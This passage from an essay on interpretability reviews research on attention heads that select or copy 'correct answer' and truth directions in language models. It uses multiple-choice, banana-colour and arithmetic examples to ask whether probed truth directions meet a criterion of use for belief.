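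To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B and added them to the keys of option A or option C. The model's answer moved to the newly marked option. The heads therefore use correctness to pick an option but carry forward the option's letter, which they write in the same way whether the option is right or only marked as right.

These heads are good candidates for heads that use a claim about correctness, because they fetch the wrong letter when the mark is on the wrong option. But like the multiple-choice head that Luger and colleagues studied, they may register only which content to repeat. The features seem to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the model computes them, because the autoencoders' errors hid the details.

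Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, looked for similar heads in 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each head, they multiplied the query at the end of the prompt by the key at the line break after each option, and took the option with the highest score as the head's choice. They picked the best head on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest:

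| Model | Test | Model's own answers correct | Best head's choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HellaSwag (continuing a text sensibly) | 33.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HaluDialogue (dialogue, from a hallucination benchmark) | 18.9% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | MMLU (exam questions) | 75.3% | 74.5% |

Two of these cases have some of the largest gaps, and one has almost none. When Tulchinskii and colleagues removed all heads of this kind from Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy fell to near chance, so the model does depend on them.

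The scores themselves are weaker evidence of use. They leave out the rotation that encodes word order, which is included in the scores that determine the head's attention, so reading them is closer to probing the head's vectors. The second row also shows that a model's answers can differ greatly from what one of its heads contains. Llama 3.1 70B did little better than random guessing among six options, although one head's vectors pointed to the right option more than two-thirds of the time.

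The same heads also do well on a task that doesn't depend on facts. Tulchinskii and colleagues asked which option corresponds to a given word, where the right option was the word itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, the twenty best heads were right at least 99.5% of the time in English. Four heads that were more accurate than the model on all four sets of real questions also ranked high on this task. These heads are therefore better described as selecting the option that fits the question than as selecting the true option.

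### When the match is the verdict

In the multiple-choice case, earlier layers mark the correct option before the heads select it. Kamath and colleagues found a different arrangement when they asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow".

They found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the prompt, as they had expected. Tracing back from "Yes", they reached "correct answer" features and, before those, a feature for "plausible properties of things". Tracing back from "No", they reached a feature for false statements about equalities and, before that, one for "discordant statements". Both paths led to features at "banana", many of them as generic as "nouns after descriptors". These features differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not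 in a way that explained the different answers.

Different heads carried the information for yellow and for red. Kamath and colleagues call the heads active for yellow concordance heads and those active for red discordance heads. In both sets, the query at the colour word reads the colour and the key at "banana" reads the fruit. Pairing yellow with banana raises the concordance heads' attention score and lowers the discordance heads' score, and pairing red with banana does the reverse.

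A simplified version shows where the verdict comes from. Let $A_c$ be the weight that a concordance head gives to "banana" and $A_d$ the weight that a discordance head gives to it. Let $p$ be the "plausible" vector that the first head writes from "banana" and $n$ the "discordant" vector that the second head writes. Together they add

$$A_c\, p + A_d\, n$$

to the stream at the colour word. Suppose each head can otherwise attend only to a position with a score of 0 and nothing to copy, and that the match with "banana" scores either 2 or −2. For yellow the heads add $0.88p + 0.12n$, and for red they add $0.12p + 0.88n$. The vectors $p$ and $n$ are the same in both cases, so the attention weights carry the whole verdict. After these heads have acted, a probe could find a direction that separates the true sentence from the false one, although neither head read such a direction.

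Kamath and colleagues tested this by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads on the yellow prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even when the adjustments were moderate. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer.

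Turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads was easier than turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads. One possible reason is that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, and the model answers "Yes" only if every check passes, while a single discordance head might be enough to produce a "No". Similarly, people can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without working out the product, because the number is far too large.

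The same heads help with arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if 6 replaces 5. At "23", the query has features for numbers separated by intervals of five. These match a key for "5" in the concordance heads and for "6" in the discordance heads. Again, the model showed no clear sign of adding the numbers first. It seems to check whether the second number fits a familiar pattern, counting up in fives.

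If any component consumed a direction as a claim about truth here, it came after the concordance heads. Those heads consumed "yellow" and "banana", which are about a colour and a fruit, and produced the "plausible" direction. Later components turn that direction into "correct answer" features and then into "Yes". They seem to depend on its accuracy, since the wrong verdict leads to the wrong answer. But the direction may be about plausibility more than truth. A green banana is plausible too, and comparing fruits with colours doesn't establish whether the banana on the table is green.

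### A match that passes a wrong sum

How closely a verdict matches the truth depends on what the heads compare. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found heads that compare something much more superficial. They asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters whether short worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", were valid. In some versions they changed one of the two 13s to another number, such as 16.

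Certain heads in the lower and middle layers, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, attended strongly between the two numbers when their digits matched and less when they didn't. If a model relies on such heads, it should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples".

All four models had serious trouble when the error was in both places. Given pairs of solutions, one with an error and one without, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of pairs correctly when the error was in one place, but only 12.39% when it was in both. Patching six consistency heads with their activations from a solution with a single error was enough to control whether the model noticed the mistake.

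All the models completed "5 + 8 =" and similar equations correctly every time, but a probe could read the correct result only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads had acted. Bertolazzi and colleagues then took the stream from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where this information was available, and added it to the stream in layer 1. This improved the model's detection of the repeated errors by around 81%.

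Before that intervention, the model contained accurate information about the right answer but did not use it to judge the solution. The consistency heads did affect the output, but they checked whether digits matched. Haiku's concordance heads come closer to checking truth, because they respond differently when 6 replaces 5, even though neither number matches the digits of 23. Haiku is also a much more capable model than these four, and the errors in the study of those models were all in one-step additions.

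### Truth in the length of a vector

Truth can also affect a model's output without changing any attention weight. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-layer toy model in which each position gives the same weight to itself and every earlier position, so the model can't attend to some of them more than others.

Each training sequence contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In most sequences both attributes are right, and in the others both are random. A model can predict the second attribute better if it keeps track of whether the first was right, because when the first is random the second is too, and what the model has memorised about the second subject won't help.

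Natural text gives a weaker version of the same incentive to track truth. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as they would have been if false events were scattered at random. If training rewards tracking truth for this reason, a truth direction has the kind of function that Millikan's account requires.

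To see how the toy model does this, let $g(x)$ be the right attribute for subject $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject for which attribute $y$ is right. Write $e$ for a token's input vector and $u$ for the vector that raises its logit. After training, the value matrix adds a multiple of the following vector at any later position:

$$\zeta = \big(\alpha_2\, e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1\, e_x\big) + \big(\beta_1\, u_{g(x)} - \beta_2\, u_y\big)$$

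The four coefficients are positive. If $y$ is the right attribute for $x$, the two terms in each bracket point in opposite directions and partly cancel. A true pair therefore leaves a shorter vector than a false one:

$$\|\zeta_{true}\|^2 = \|\zeta_{false}\|^2 - 2\alpha_1\alpha_2 - 2\beta_1\beta_2$$

The model then divides the stream by its length, so a component of a given size ends up larger when the stream is shorter. Suppose all four coefficients are 1, so that $\zeta$ has a squared length of 0 for a true pair and 4 for a false one. Suppose also that the rest of the stream is perpendicular to $\zeta$, has a squared length of 5, and includes a component of 1 towards the right attribute for the second subject. After normalisation, that component is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ if the first pair was true and $1/\sqrt{9} \approx 0.33$ if it was false. In the false case, the stream also has an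 uncancelled component of 1 towards the right attribute for the first subject, so the two attributes tie and the model's prediction is less confident.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear probe can separate true from false pairs at the first attribute if the model has a normalisation step, and that no linear probe can if it doesn't. In this model, the truth direction appears only after the vector has been rescaled. The earlier formulas for selection and copying hold the normalisation fixed, so they would not capture this effect. The model compares a subject with its attribute by adding vectors that cancel. Haiku's concordance heads make a similar comparison, but by multiplying a query by a key.

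When Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the attention weights, with 99% of the pairs true, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches but began to separate true from false only after about 7,500. Models with more than one layer sometimes encoded truth at the first attribute and then copied it to the second subject. Sometimes they instead compared the first pair directly from the second subject.

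They don't expect full-sized models to work in exactly this way, but a larger model behaves as the hypothesis predicts. After two false sentences, Llama 3 8B gave the right word in the next sentence a probability 4.55 times lower than after true ones. Adding a truth direction in layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. The direction can therefore affect the model's output, but the route this effect takes is unclear because they added the direction to every position's stream.

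### How truth directions arise and reach the output

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured which components write truth directions in 14 small models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini read the residual stream at the full stop. Because that token is the same in both sentences, any difference there must have arrived through attention.

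The measure is the chance that a true sentence scores higher along the direction than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. In all 14 models, in the layer where truth was easiest to read, the attention heads' combined output separated true sentences from false ones better than the MLP's output did. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the measure was 0.845 for the heads and 0.734 for the MLP.

In the next few layers, the MLPs made truth harder to read. Removing them from the three layers after the peak raised the figure in all nine models tested, from 0.574 to 0.785 in TinyLlama-1.1B and from 0.793 to 0.846 in Qwen2.5-3B. Removing attention from those layers usually lowered it. The MLPs made truth harder to read partly because they write against the truth direction, but this effect was small, about 0.014 per intervention. Some of what they write at right angles to the direction seems to help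 later layers, because removing it made truth harder to read in three of six models.

Vicidomini describes attention as propagating the truth direction, which suggests copying. But these measurements cover everything the heads write, and the concordance heads show that a head can write a truth direction by selecting where to attend. Separating the two would require freezing the attention weights computed for the false sentence while taking the value vectors from the true one.

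Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, studied how correctness reaches the output. Their direction concerns whether the model is about to answer a maths problem correctly, not whether a statement in the text is true. They averaged each head's output at the end of the prompt, separately for problems the model got right and those it got wrong, and took the difference.

Most heads contain some information about correctness, but it affects the answer in only a few. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dutta and colleagues pushed eight heads along their correctness directions and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 65.0% to 83.7%. Pushing a single head raised it to 75.1%, and pushing all eight the opposite way lowered it to 46.8%. An older method, which steers the heads where correctness is easiest to read, lowered the same model's accuracy on a harder set of problems from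 40.8% to 23.6%.

The experiment shows what the direction can do to the output, but much less about what it usually does, so it doesn't establish that these heads normally signal whether the model knows the answer. The prompts asked for an answer without working. Correct responses tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and Dutta and colleagues chose heads partly for their ability to promote such openings. The steered model often wrote out a short calculation and so got the problem right. In their comparison of layers, the pushes were also about 16 standard deviations in Llama and 26 in Qwen3-4B, producing values the model would never reach by itself.

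### From a probe to a use

Finding a truth direction with a probe isn't enough to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, because the model might not use that information, as Qwen didn't use the correct sum.

The information may also concern something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on almost any set of test sentences. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts in earlier work, the accuracy of an existing kind of probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's direction for affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, which it got almost exactly backwards. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

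A direction also depends on the wording of the prompts used to find it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for whether a model is being tested, using many wordings of the same contrast. Directions built from different examples with the same wording were almost identical (cosine 0.9995), while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. Researchers often build truth directions in the same way, though Noël did not measure how much those vary with wording.

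Evidence of copying also shows that the information is available where a later component could use it. Vicidomini's truth signal at the full stop is an example, if heads copied it there. To meet the criterion of use, we would still have to intervene on what a later component reads.

Evidence of selection shows more about belief, because a head that attends differently has already responded to the direction. In the multiple-choice case, that response also changed the answer as we would expect if the features meant "correct". This satisfies the causal part of the criterion. But the criterion also requires a role appropriate for belief, and it is harder to say whether picking an option is such a role.

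The yes-or-no questions seem closer to belief, since a person who says that bananas are yellow is normally expressing a belief. In a similar experiment, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and altered its supposed truth representations. Herrmann and Levinstein, discussing this experiment, accept that if the model then systematically does worse, this is evidence that it uses those representations. But the concordance heads help to produce the model's conclusion about bananas, so changing their queries changes that conclusion. To test whether the model relies on the conclusion, one would have to leave those heads alone and change the "plausible" direction where later components read it.

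### Is sorting by correctness enough for belief?

One objection is that a mechanism can sort things by correctness without believing anything about them. A vending machine has to tell real coins from fakes to work properly, but we don't say that it believes a coin is real. The machine uses the result only to accept or reject the coin, but a belief can affect many decisions. Someone who believes that bananas are yellow can answer a quiz question, choose a crayon or notice that the bananas on a shop sign are the wrong color.

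The obvious reply is that belief comes in degrees on Herrmann and Levinstein's account, and that narrow uses can add up to a wide range. A vending machine has only one such use, while Haiku's concordance and discordance heads help to check both colours and sums. If the same direction helped a model to answer questions, give advice and spot errors, it would be hard to say why its use fell short of belief, unless it failed the other criteria.

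This reply is right about what would count as evidence, but there is little of it so far. Even if a model uses the same heads for two tasks, those heads may write different directions, or later components may use the same direction differently. Both of Haiku's tasks also end in "Yes" or "No". The multiple-choice heads work across many subjects, but they respond to whatever fits the question, including a repeated word.

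A better test would change a verdict in one task and look for effects in another. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a buyer who wants to save money and asks a model to choose between a $50 record player and a $75 one. If an experimenter pushed the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, the model might recommend the $75 player "because it is cheaper". For Haiku, an experimenter could find the direction that the concordance heads write when they check a comparison of two numbers, reverse it while the model gives advice, and see whether the recommendation changes in this way. Repeating the change in only the queries and keys of later heads, and then in only their values, would show whether the model used the verdict to choose what to retrieve or carried it forward into its answer.
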